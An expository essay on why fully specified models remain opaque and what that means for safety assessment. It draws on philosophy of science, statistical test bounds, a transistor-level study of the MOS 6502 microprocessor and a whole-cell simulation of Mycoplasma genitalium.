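# Fully known but opaque models: what makes them interpretable enough for safety assessment

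## Knowing every parameter and still not understanding the model

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through long chains of simple arithmetic on numbers called weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students in a deep learning course learn to understand this code. Training then sets the network's millions of weights automatically, by adjusting them over many example pictures. Anyone with the file of weights can read each one and compute any intermediate result, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

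A model is fully specified when people have its equations or architecture and the value of every parameter, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. A parameter is a number fixed inside the model, such as a weight in a neural network or a reaction rate in a cell simulation. A model is opaque when people can run and inspect it but cannot derive or explain its behaviour from what they see. Trained networks are opaque in this sense, and large simulations of cells and the climate can be too. Opacity matters for safety because an assessor has to vouch for the model's behaviour in cases that nobody has run yet.

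### Running, predicting and explaining

A full specification of a model guarantees only that people can run it, though that is valuable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers who study neural networks can measure exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside the network at any point. Biologists cannot do this with a cell. Yet scientific knowledge of the networks remains incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the gap using three levels that David Marr proposed in 1982 for analyzing any machine that processes information: what the computation is for, which algorithm carries it out, and how the hardware implements that algorithm. For neural networks, researchers know essentially everything at the third level but are mostly missing the first two.

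Physicists have long used a further ability, predicting what a model will do without running it, as a test of understanding. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, takes the test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. Her example is a simple, basically linear model of a nerve cell in the visual system. Anyone who knows the model can predict without a computer that more light in the cell's excitatory field will produce a stronger response. Few people could make a comparable prediction about a trained network from reading its weights.

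Explaining a system takes more than predicting what it will do. De Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that forecasts every observation correctly but gives no hint of how. Its users could predict an outcome, but they could not say what produces it or what would change if some part of the system were different. This matters to an assessor when conditions change, because a track record covers only the conditions under which it was compiled.

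Philosophers of science usually call this lack of knowledge epistemic opacity, a term from Paul Humphreys. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. In his view, computer simulations qualify because they run too many steps too fast for any human or group of humans to follow in practice. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in the resulting mountain of tape without already having those concepts.

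In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds that Humphreys does not make clear what counts as a relevant element, and he sees a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated system at a given moment, scientists can know them well enough and the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a simulation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is too narrow, since a person might be sure of every sum and still not see why the result came out as it did. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

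Beisbart's definition of opacity suits safety work better because it allows degrees and concerns outcomes. Unlike a philosopher defining opacity in general, an assessor has a particular question to answer, and that question determines which elements are relevant. For example, someone who must show that a network never issues one particular command can ignore most of what the network does.

### A model of something, and a model that is the thing itself

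The word "model" has two meanings here. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner note that statisticians call any deep learning system a model, whatever its purpose, while philosophers of science reserve the word for a structure that someone built to represent something else. A cell simulation is a model in the philosophers' sense because it was built to represent a cell, and it may misrepresent the cell even when the computer solves every equation correctly.

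Beisbart illustrates the gap with a climate simulation by the British Met Office. In one run, the modelled global average sea level may rise by 0.44 metres over some period. Concluding that the real sea will rise by about that much is a separate step. Even if the program solves its equations properly, the equations may not fit the real ocean. Checking whether they do, which is called validation, takes evidence from outside the computer.

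A language model or image classifier under safety assessment differs from a cell simulation because the network is the system people will use, not a stand-in for something else. An assessor who works out what the network does has worked out what the deployed system's central component does. The assessor must still know what inputs the network will receive and what its outputs will cause. A cell simulation, however, must be both understood and validated against real cells, and success at one does not make up for failure at the other.

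### What clean tests can establish

A safety claim is the statement that an assessment has to support, together with the inputs and conditions it covers. An example is "The network will give no dangerous answer to the public." A record of tests in which the network gave no dangerous answer does not establish this claim by itself, because nearly all the inputs the claim covers are untested. Assessors usually rely on sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and generalising from the results.

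Statisticians can say exactly how far this goes. Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of the inputs it will meet, and testers draw *n* inputs independently from that same population. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the testers look for the value of *p* at which a spotless run would still have a 5% chance of happening:

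(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event being studied. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large, and medical researchers call it the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but warns that seeing no events does not prove that a treatment never causes them.

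With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%, or one failure in roughly 3,300 uses. That may be enough for a photo album, but a system that handles a million requests a day could have the same test record and still fail 300 times a day. Testers would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

The condition on how testers draw the inputs limits the rule more than the arithmetic does. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. It applies to kinds of input in the same way. If only 50 of the 10,000 tests were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh inputs is about 6%. There is no bound for a kind of input that never appeared in the tests. If such inputs make up 1% of real use, the model might fail on every one of them,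 so the ceiling on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. An attacker who searches for inputs that cause failure also does not draw from the testers' distribution.

Opacity also makes failures harder to investigate. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares language models with aircraft. Crash investigators use flight recorders and wreckage to find a cause, and designers change the next aeroplane accordingly. With a language model, Schliesser argues, investigators can see how an output contributed to an accident but often cannot be confident which instructions or internal states produced it, which makes it harder to learn from the error. He perhaps understates one advantage of language models. Someone who has the weights and has logged the input and any random choices can replay the failure and record every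 internal number, which no crash investigator can do with an engine, though they still lack a way to interpret those numbers.

An assessor has to reason from the model's internals to say more about untried inputs than sampling allows. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can include this reasoning alongside test results. The same kind of reasoning can also produce a mechanistic estimate, which is a failure rate calculated from the model's structure without sampling its outputs.

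### Whether known weights make a network a "white box"

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see only its inputs and outputs. In late 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in the essay *AI is easy to control* that neural networks are the opposite. They reasoned that developers can read and overwrite everything inside a network, and can analyse and alter it as they like at practically no cost, which nobody can do with a human brain.

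Critics objected mainly to the word "analyse". A trained network resembles an enormous compiled program with a billion unlabelled variables, no documentation and no source code. Most software engineers would call such a program closer to a black box than a white one, even though they could inspect every bit and step through its execution. Researchers were spending months working out how small parts of already outdated language models worked.

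Defenders of the white-box label replied by arguing about control instead of understanding. A network is differentiable, so a computer can efficiently calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the output, and a developer can use that calculation to train the network towards the behaviour they want. The defenders held that this is enough for adequate control and that understanding the mechanism is a bonus. But a system can be easy to reshape without being easy to understand, like a sealed box with many knobs on the outside. It can also be easy to understand but impossible to adjust, as with an old thermostat whose dial is broken.

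The dispute over terms matters for safety assessment because the two sides are describing different things that an assessor might want. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, ranked it among his more nitpicky points, well below his worries about competition and coordination between developers. Training a network towards good behaviour changes the network but does not show whether the change holds on inputs outside the training data. To find out, developers still have to sample its behaviour or look inside it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to the essay, seems right to argue that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that there is a huge gap between having them and understanding them, and that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines the hope. Chirimuuta had reached a similar position three years earlier. She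 thought it wrong to call networks literal black boxes, given how much their builders know about the internals, but she also thought that how networks arrive at particular answers is often quite opaque.

### Understanding as compression

Lillicrap and Kording explain the wide gap between knowing a network's parameters and understanding it by arguing that people understand what they can describe compactly, and that trained networks may have no compact description. They compare noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with Go. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Each rule helps a little, but any small set leaves out much of the information. A network that plays Go well reflects that complexity.

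The same goes for recognising objects. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song mentions a red one. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. They therefore advise scientists to study how networks learn, which can be described briefly. This advice is of limited help to an assessor, who has to judge one finished network. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing the finished network, and they do not claim to have proved that it is beyond understanding.

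Understanding requires more than compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is shorter than the original and no more enlightening. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, make the same point with astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, which can be used to predict where Venus will be next because they capture regularities in how planets move. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by writing it in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about planets, because shorthand exploits only regularities in the notation.

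Queloz and Beckmann use a standard formula from information theory. Let *D* be the observations, *M* a model of them, and *L* the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the data if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*).

The first term measures how much information it takes to write down the model, and the second measures how much more it takes to record everything the model fails to predict. Developers who optimise a system for prediction alone can make the second term small by letting the first become enormous. Queloz and Beckmann call the result "opaque understanding", and they put many deep learning systems and large climate models in this class.

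The formula also applies to explanations of networks. If *D* is what the network does and *M* is an explanation of it, then *L*(*D*|*M*) is one measure of what the explanation misses. This measure can be misleading for safety assessment. Suppose an explanation accounts for everything except a failure on one input in 10,000. Recording where those failures occur takes only about 0.0015 bits per input, so by this measure the explanation is almost perfect, even though it omits the failures the assessor wanted to know about.

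### Whether predictive power costs understanding

If accurate models tend to be incompressible, then more accurate models may be harder to understand. Chirimuuta argues that they are, at least when they model what nerve cells compute. An algorithm from 1986 uses a fairly simple rule to estimate arm movements from activity in the brain's motor cortex, and she judges it highly intelligible, inaccurate as a representation and surprisingly useful. A neural network from 2012 does the same job more accurately but is opaque. She adds that writing out the network's equations by hand would not make it easier to understand, because they would be nonlinear and contain far more terms than the older model had.

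In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks that understanding from neural networks is limited chiefly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by opacity or complexity. Her leading example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and any counter with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind moves to the nearest free square. After several rounds the board is segregated. People learn the same thing from the model whether they run it in one programming language or another, or with coins on a checkerboard, so much of the implementation can stay hidden. The model failed to explain real cities for lack of evidence that people move house for such reasons.

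Crook and Kästner answer Chirimuuta more directly. They say she conflates how easily people understand a model with how much the model helps them understand something else. A complicated network may be hard to understand and still, after enough analysis, reveal more about the brain than a simple equation would. They also separate two sources of opacity. Training produces a network without an explanation of how it works, and that explanation, once somebody extracts it, may be long. Better analysis can supply the explanation but may not shorten it.

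This is a persuasive defence of neural networks in brain research, but it is less reassuring for someone assessing a network for release. Sullivan, like Crook and Kästner, is concerned with understanding a phenomenon beyond the model, whereas for the assessor the model is the phenomenon. Crook and Kästner accept that an individual model may well involve a trade-off between predictive success and ease of understanding, which is the trade-off an assessor of networks faces. Someone assessing a cell simulation also has Sullivan's problem of understanding a phenomenon beyond the model. Her point about implementation helps in both cases, though, because it means that an assessor needs to understand only what bears on the claim.

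Scientists and engineers have three main ways to understand a model whose parameters they already know. Simplification replaces the full model with a smaller "reduced model" that gives nearly the same answers to a stated question. Decomposition divides the model into parts whose functions people can describe separately. Mechanistic explanation describes how the parts produce the model's behaviour, which lets people predict what it will do in untried cases.

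An explanation can match a model's outputs but be wrong about the mechanism, and its predictions may then fail on the inputs that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's. Researchers test how faithful an explanation is in this second sense by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

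## A microprocessor with every transistor known

The MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975, and its close variants ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's VCS games console. Engineers understand the chip at every level, so researchers can test a method of explanation on it by comparing the result with the known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience this way. They had the complete wiring, complete recordings and the freedom to alter any part, much like someone who assesses a neural network from its weights, yet most of the methods revealed little about how the chip works.

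### From photographs to a running simulation

Engineers had laid out the 6502 by hand on drafting boards, and no digital version of the design was available. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe how they recovered the design from the chip itself. They photographed the surface, stripped the chip down to its silicon base, photographed it again and aligned the two images. They then traced every layer as polygons, so that a program could work out the wiring from how the polygons overlapped. The team made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected each one while tracing.

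This work produced a netlist, which lists every transistor and what its terminals connect to. Each transistor on this chip acts as a switch, and the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can pass between the other two. With the netlist and that rule, a computer can calculate the state of the whole chip step by step. The photographs showed 3,510 transistors. From the surrounding circuits, the team inferred another 1,018 that only hold wires at a default voltage. After the team added the console's graphics chip to the simulation, it ran real Atari games, which is good evidence that the netlist is right.

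Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", as a neuroscientist might record an animal during three tasks. They simulated the first ten seconds of each game as it started up. Nobody played the games, because the simulation ran at about 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousand times slower than the real chip, and the joystick hardware had not been reconstructed.

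### Removing transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists often study a brain region by damaging it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent to every transistor in the chip, one at a time. They forced the transistor to stay on, started each game and checked whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
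|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two of the games fail | 200 |
| One of the games fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist who saw the last row might announce that they had discovered Donkey Kong transistors. Each finding behind that row is true. With one particular transistor stuck on, Donkey Kong does not start but the other two games do. The finding is also causal, because the experimenters changed that transistor and nothing else.

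It is misleading because no transistor on the chip has a job that concerns Donkey Kong. Suppose a transistor belongs to the circuit that adds numbers, and the circuit gets only certain sums wrong when that transistor sticks. A game that needs one of those sums while starting up will crash and other games will run normally, even though the transistor does the same work in all of them. If Jonas and Kording had tried a fourth game, some of the 186 would probably have mattered for that game too.

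The same caution applies to the 1,565 transistors with no effect, because a program that uses other instructions might depend on some of them. If the safety claim were "the system still works when this transistor fails", the experiment would support it only for three start-up sequences.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic, at every step. They could then have linked a failure to that operation. But an experimenter has to know which operations the chip performs before isolating one.

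### Recording the chip as if it were a brain

The other methods used the wiring diagram or recordings of normal activity. Jonas and Kording first took the part of the chip that holds three of its registers, each of which stores one number, and ran an algorithm that sorts transistors into types by how they connect. Some of the groups made sense. One contained transistors that hold a value in step with the clock, and two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. However, all these transistors are physically of one type, and the groups did not explain how the processor works.

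Jonas and Kording then counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", like a nerve cell's. Neuroscientists often plot how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of what the animal sees, which they call the cell's tuning. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning. The researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five they present in detail was directly connected with brightness. They suspect the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

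Correlations between transistors were also misleading, because they made the transistors look independent when they were not. In a sample of 64 transistors during Space Invaders, most pairs were almost uncorrelated. But when Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to make the transistors independent, the shuffled data badly misrepresented how often many transistors switched together. Recordings from nerve cells show the same combination of weak correlations in pairs and strong correlations in groups, and researchers often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The chip shows that a very simple kind of interaction can produce this pattern.

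Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the combined activity of many cells, so Jonas and Kording also averaged transistor switching within small regions of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals, with different rhythms in different regions. These rhythms are a by-product of the chip's computation and reveal little about how information flows through it.

They used the same averages to test for Granger causality, a statistical measure of whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past provides. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong, it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. These errors occurred even though Jonas and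 Kording had placed their recording sites in circuits whose functions they already knew.

Dimensionality reduction came closest to success. This family of methods describes thousands of signals as mixtures of a few. Jonas and Kording arranged the activity of all 3,510 transistors over 100,000 time steps in a table *X* and looked for two much smaller tables, *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, such that

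*X* ≈ *WH*.

One of the small tables shows how each component changes over time, and the other shows how strongly each transistor takes part in it. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable picture, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but Jonas and Kording could name the components only because they already had a list of named signals. Finding the clock also does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

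### How engineers describe the chip

An engineer starts with what the chip does for a programmer. The chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers. One level down, a decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that connect the registers to the arithmetic logic unit. That unit has an adder for whole bytes, built partly from circuits that each add single bits and pass on a carry. These circuits consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.

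People can use the description at each level without knowing the one below. Programmers wrote software for the 6502 for decades using its published instruction set, while James and colleagues note that the physical components that carried out those instructions remained unknown. An engineer could also build a gate differently without changing the description of the adder, as long as the gate gave the same outputs.

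These levels make claims about untried inputs much easier to check. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an adder gives the right answer for every pair of bytes, with or without an incoming carry, a total of 131,072 cases. If the adder is a chain of eight identical one-bit circuits, each with three inputs, the assessor can check one circuit on its eight possible input combinations and check how the carry passes along the chain. Together, these checks establish whether the adder is correct in every case, including those nobody has tried.

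The descriptions of the 6502 also have limits. Its instruction codes run from 0 to 255, and the designers left 105 of them undefined, as masswerk.at's *6502 “Illegal” Opcodes Demystified* recounts. The instruction set doesn't define what those codes do, but an engineer can often work it out from the wiring of the decoder, which recognises an instruction by checking only some of its bits. One undefined code matches both the pattern for "load register A" and the pattern for "load register X", so the chip loads the same value into both registers. An engineer who knows this mechanism can predict the result before trying the code.

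For at least one instruction code, the 6502's complete wiring is not enough to predict the result. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* explains that this code makes the chip read and write register A at the same time. The result depends on voltages that vary with the individual chip, its power supply and its temperature. On one Atari computer, the same inputs gave 70 when the processor was cold, then 102, then 110 as it warmed up. The simulation cannot reproduce this because it treats transistors as simple switches. The 6502 is therefore fully specified as a network of switches, but its physical behaviour is not, so a safety claim about the real chip would have to exclude such codes or rely on hardware tests.

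Engineers can reason in this way because they know how to divide the chip into the right parts. Jonas and Kording had data on every wire and voltage and could intervene anywhere, but nothing in the data marked which transistors formed an adder. An intervention can show what depends on a part, but the experimenter has to choose the parts. Jonas and Kording removed single transistors, so their experiment measured the importance of single transistors.

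### Whether the chip was a fair test

Neuroscientists were divided when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier but never got around to it.

One objection is that a small team designed the 6502, whereas brains evolved. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but reply that many of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, since it has fewer modules, one kind of transistor and no randomness. A method that misses a tidy structure that is certainly there is hard to trust on a system whose structure may be untidy. The reply is strong, but averaging over many noisy cells with overlapping functions may still work better in a brain than on a chip where disabling any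 one of almost half the transistors stops every game.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers to test the methods on trained networks, which resemble brains more closely than a microprocessor does and run algorithms that nobody designed. The results she reviews suggest that tuning is a poor guide in these networks too, because how selectively a unit responds to one kind of input matters much less for the network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong selectivity can even accompany worse performance. The problem with tuning is therefore not limited to designed systems.

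Lindsay also warns that researchers who test a method on a system whose workings are already known may credit the method with an answer they partly supplied themselves. Jonas and Kording picked six components for interpretability and matched them to known signals, which shows how easily this could happen. Lindsay proposes using a method to form a hypothesis about the network and then running a new experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

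Another objection is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods without a hypothesis. They largely concede this, calling their use of the methods "naïve" and saying that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, argues that the main lesson is that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, rather than data. It extends this criticism to research on AI models, including experiments that alter a language model's internal activity, and describes all of this work as mapping correlations. That description is unfair to experiments that intervene, since they establish causes. But the removal experiment on the 6502 also established causes, and it still needed a theory of the parts. Theories are also harder to find for brains than for chips. Jonas and Kording point out that the brain has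 an enormous number of possible models, and that guessing and testing may never find the right one unless the brain is fairly simple.

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the same simulation and games to test whether better methods could succeed where the standard ones had failed. They disturbed each transistor that had distinct activity, doing so at many moments, and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. The effects depended heavily on timing. One transistor with a link to the clock circuitry affected many others at one moment but few or none at two earlier ones. A removal experiment that keeps a transistor stuck throughout a run cannot show this dependence on timing.

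Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to identify cause and effect from recordings of undisturbed activity, using the results of their disturbances as the correct answers. They trained it on one half of the chip and tested it on the other. A perfect ranking of the transistor pairs would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.01 because so few pairs are causally linked. The network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, compared with 0.13 for the best of the standard methods, which included correlation and Granger causality. It did about as well on the two games it had not trained on.

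This large improvement supports the view that the standard methods were partly to blame. But it depended on thousands of interventions on the same chip, which researchers could not perform on a brain. The network's output is a list of which transistors influence which others. Even with a perfect list, someone would still have to work out which groups of transistors form a register or an adder.

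## A whole-cell model of a bacterium

The builders of a simulated cell choose its parts, so they don't have to find them as researchers studying the 6502's wiring do. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes and one of the smallest known genomes. The model covers every gene whose function biologists had identified, and it follows the cell's molecules until the cell divides.

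### Twenty-eight submodels and one shared state

Modeling a whole cell takes several kinds of mathematics, partly because biologists have measured some processes in detail and hardly understand others. Karr and colleagues therefore sorted the genes into 28 processes, such as metabolism and DNA copying, and built and tested a separate submodel for each. For metabolism they used flux balance analysis, which assumes that the cell adjusts its reaction rates to grow as well as it can. They modeled the breakdown of RNA and proteins as random events with a known average rate, and used differential equations for the final splitting of the cell.

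The submodels are connected through 16 shared variables, which include the number of copies of each molecule, the reaction rates and the cell's shape. At the start of each simulated second, the program divides the shared supplies among the submodels. Each submodel then calculates what its own process does during that second, and the program updates the shared variables. In outline, if *x* is the shared state and *x*ᵢ is what submodel *i* receives of it,

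*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + Δ₁(*x*₁(*t*)) + … + Δ₂₈(*x*₂₈(*t*)).

The program repeats this loop thousands of times before the cell divides. The method assumes that the processes barely affect each other within one second, although they can affect each other strongly over many seconds.

Karr and colleagues drew on more than 900 publications and more than 1,900 measured parameters. According to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the program is nearly 3,000 pages of code. Another review, *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, reports that simulating one division took 10 hours, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. In *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, Karr, Williams and colleagues (2015) give a longer time, about one day on one processor core, and count 1,462 quantitative parameters.

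The program is fully specified, but not all of its parameter values are established facts about the bacterium. Many came from other organisms, and some published measurements were incompatible. For example, the measured DNA content of a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. When the modellers first ran the combined model with published values, the simulated cell grew at the wrong rate. They adjusted the parameters using an averaged version of the model that needed less computation, then tuned the full model by hand.

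### Why the cell cycle varied less than its stages

Karr and colleagues wanted to know why the simulated cells took different times to divide. In the model, a cell prepares to copy its DNA, copies it, then splits. Across 128 simulated cells, the relative spread in duration was 64.3% for preparation, 38.5% for copying and 4.4% for splitting, but only 9.4% for the whole cycle.

They started with the preparation stage. Copying can begin only when enough molecules of a protein called DnaA have gathered at one place on the chromosome. Cells that started with more free DnaA tended to finish this stage sooner, but this explained only about half of the variation (*R*² = 0.49). The rest came from chance events during the run, as the cell made new DnaA and DnaA molecules attached to the chromosome and fell off.

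Next they looked at the supply of dNTPs, the building blocks of DNA. Copying ran fast at first and then slowed abruptly when the cell used up its stock, because from then on it could copy only as fast as it made new dNTPs. A cell that was slow to start copying had more time to build up a stock, so it copied faster once it started, which partly made up for the delay.

The effect on the total follows from the formula for the variance of a sum. If *I* is the time spent preparing and *R* is the time spent copying, then

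Var(*I* + *R*) = Var(*I*) + Var(*R*) + 2 Cov(*I*, *R*).

The covariance is negative because long preparation tends to occur with short copying. Part of the drop to 9.4% occurs because a given number of minutes is a smaller percentage of a longer total, but the negative covariance reduces the spread further.

Nobody had written this compensation into the program. Karr and colleagues found it by analysing the output much as they would a laboratory experiment, rather than by deriving it from the equations. They noticed a pattern, examined the records of individual cells and plotted one quantity against another. The computer had logged every molecule, so they had better data than a laboratory could provide. They also knew each submodel's rules, so they could explain why a larger stock would speed up copying.

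The explanation is short enough to use without a computer. For instance, it implies that the link between late starts and fast copying should disappear if the dNTP supply is held constant. Running the model with a constant supply would test the explanation's faithfulness to the model more directly than the correlations do. It would not show whether real bacteria behave this way, and Karr and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

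### Deleted genes and missing energy

An assessor might use such a model to support the claim that a bacterium cannot grow without a certain gene. Karr and colleagues deleted each of the 525 genes in turn, in more than 3,000 simulations, and compared the results with an earlier laboratory study. The model predicted whether a gene was essential with 79% accuracy. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* lists 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so calling every gene essential would already be about 73% accurate, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same genes.

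The model wrongly predicted that cells would die without a gene called *lpdA*, which the laboratory study had classed as non-essential. When Karr and colleagues grew the real mutant, it survived but grew much more slowly. They suspected that another enzyme was doing the missing enzyme's job, but less well. They searched the genome and found Nox, an enzyme with a similar sequence. In the model, Nox needed only about 5% of its maximum capacity to produce the observed growth. The evidence for Nox was indirect, but the modellers could trace the error to one reaction and propose a specific correction.

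Karr and colleagues could not find the source of a much larger discrepancy in the cell's energy budget. The simulated processes used far less energy than the cell produces. The paper reports the size of the gap inconsistently. In the text, the gap is 44%, but in a figure caption, 44.3% is the share that the processes account for. Karr and colleagues mention possible causes, such as maintenance costs and reactions that waste energy, but don't settle on one. The real cell's energy use remains partly unexplained, even though the computer can list every energy-consuming event in the simulated cell.

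### Working back from behaviour to causes

The DREAM8 challenge tested whether people could find the causes of a simulated cell's behaviour from its outputs. The organisers changed 15 parameters so that the cell took 33% longer to double. Teams got the model's structure, the original parameter values and a list of 30 parameters that included the 15 changed ones. They also got eight kinds of simulated measurement, including growth, RNA levels and reaction rates, and could request up to 50 more datasets that showed the effect of doubling or halving a parameter on the list. They had 15 weeks to recover the 30 values.

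This was easier than working with a real cell. The teams had to estimate only 2% of the parameters, and their data contained no measurement error. The scoring service also mistakenly revealed how far each attempt was from the true values, and four teams used this information to bring their estimates closer to those values.

The organisers measured how far the estimated values were from the true ones (the parameter error) and how far the resulting cell's behaviour was from that of the altered cell (the prediction error).

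| Team | Used the leaked information | Parameter error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | Yes | 2.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.052 |
| New Dream | Yes | 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.023 |
| Alucinatori | Yes | 1.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.041 |
| Whole-Sale Modelers | No | 3.61 × 10⁻³ | 0.111 |
| CU | No | 3.56 × 10⁻³ | 0.688 |

Team Crux estimated the true parameter values almost exactly, yet New Dream matched the cell's behaviour more closely with worse estimates. This can happen because two runs with identical parameters still differ by chance. Whole-Sale Modelers and CU had nearly equal parameter errors, but their prediction errors differed about sixfold. A close match in behaviour was therefore weak evidence that a team had found the right parameter values.

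Whole-Sale Modelers did best among the teams that ignored the leak. Karr and colleagues credit them with correctly identifying whether 12 of the 15 altered parameters had been raised or lowered. But the organisers had lowered 13 of the 15, so guessing "lowered" every time would have got 13 right.

Chance was not the only obstacle, because different causes can also produce the same output. Take the amount of one kind of RNA in a cell. If the cell makes it at rate *k* and it has a half-life *h*, the amount settles at

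*m* = *kh* / ln 2.

Doubling *k* and halving *h* leaves *m* unchanged, so measuring the amount alone cannot separate the two. Researchers can separate them by also measuring how often the machinery that makes RNA is bound to the gene, which gives information about *k*. Karr and colleagues conclude that measurements of individual molecules usually help to identify parameters, while more data on the behaviour of the whole cell usually do not.

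Unlike the teams, an assessor with the finished model can look up every parameter. But if they try to find which part caused an unusual output by studying only outputs, they face the same ambiguity as the teams. The challenge provides less evidence about how much interventions would help, since seven of the ten teams requested none of the extra datasets.

### Newer models of *E. coli* and a minimal cell

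*M. genitalium* is hard to study in the laboratory, and Karr and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a thorough test of their approach would need a more convenient organism, such as *E. coli*. Researchers have since built a large mechanistic model of *E. coli*. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, a review, describes it as a way to evaluate large datasets of different kinds, and reports that testing the model exposed inconsistencies. Such tests can show that published measurements cannot all be right, which is valuable even when the model's predictions are uncertain.

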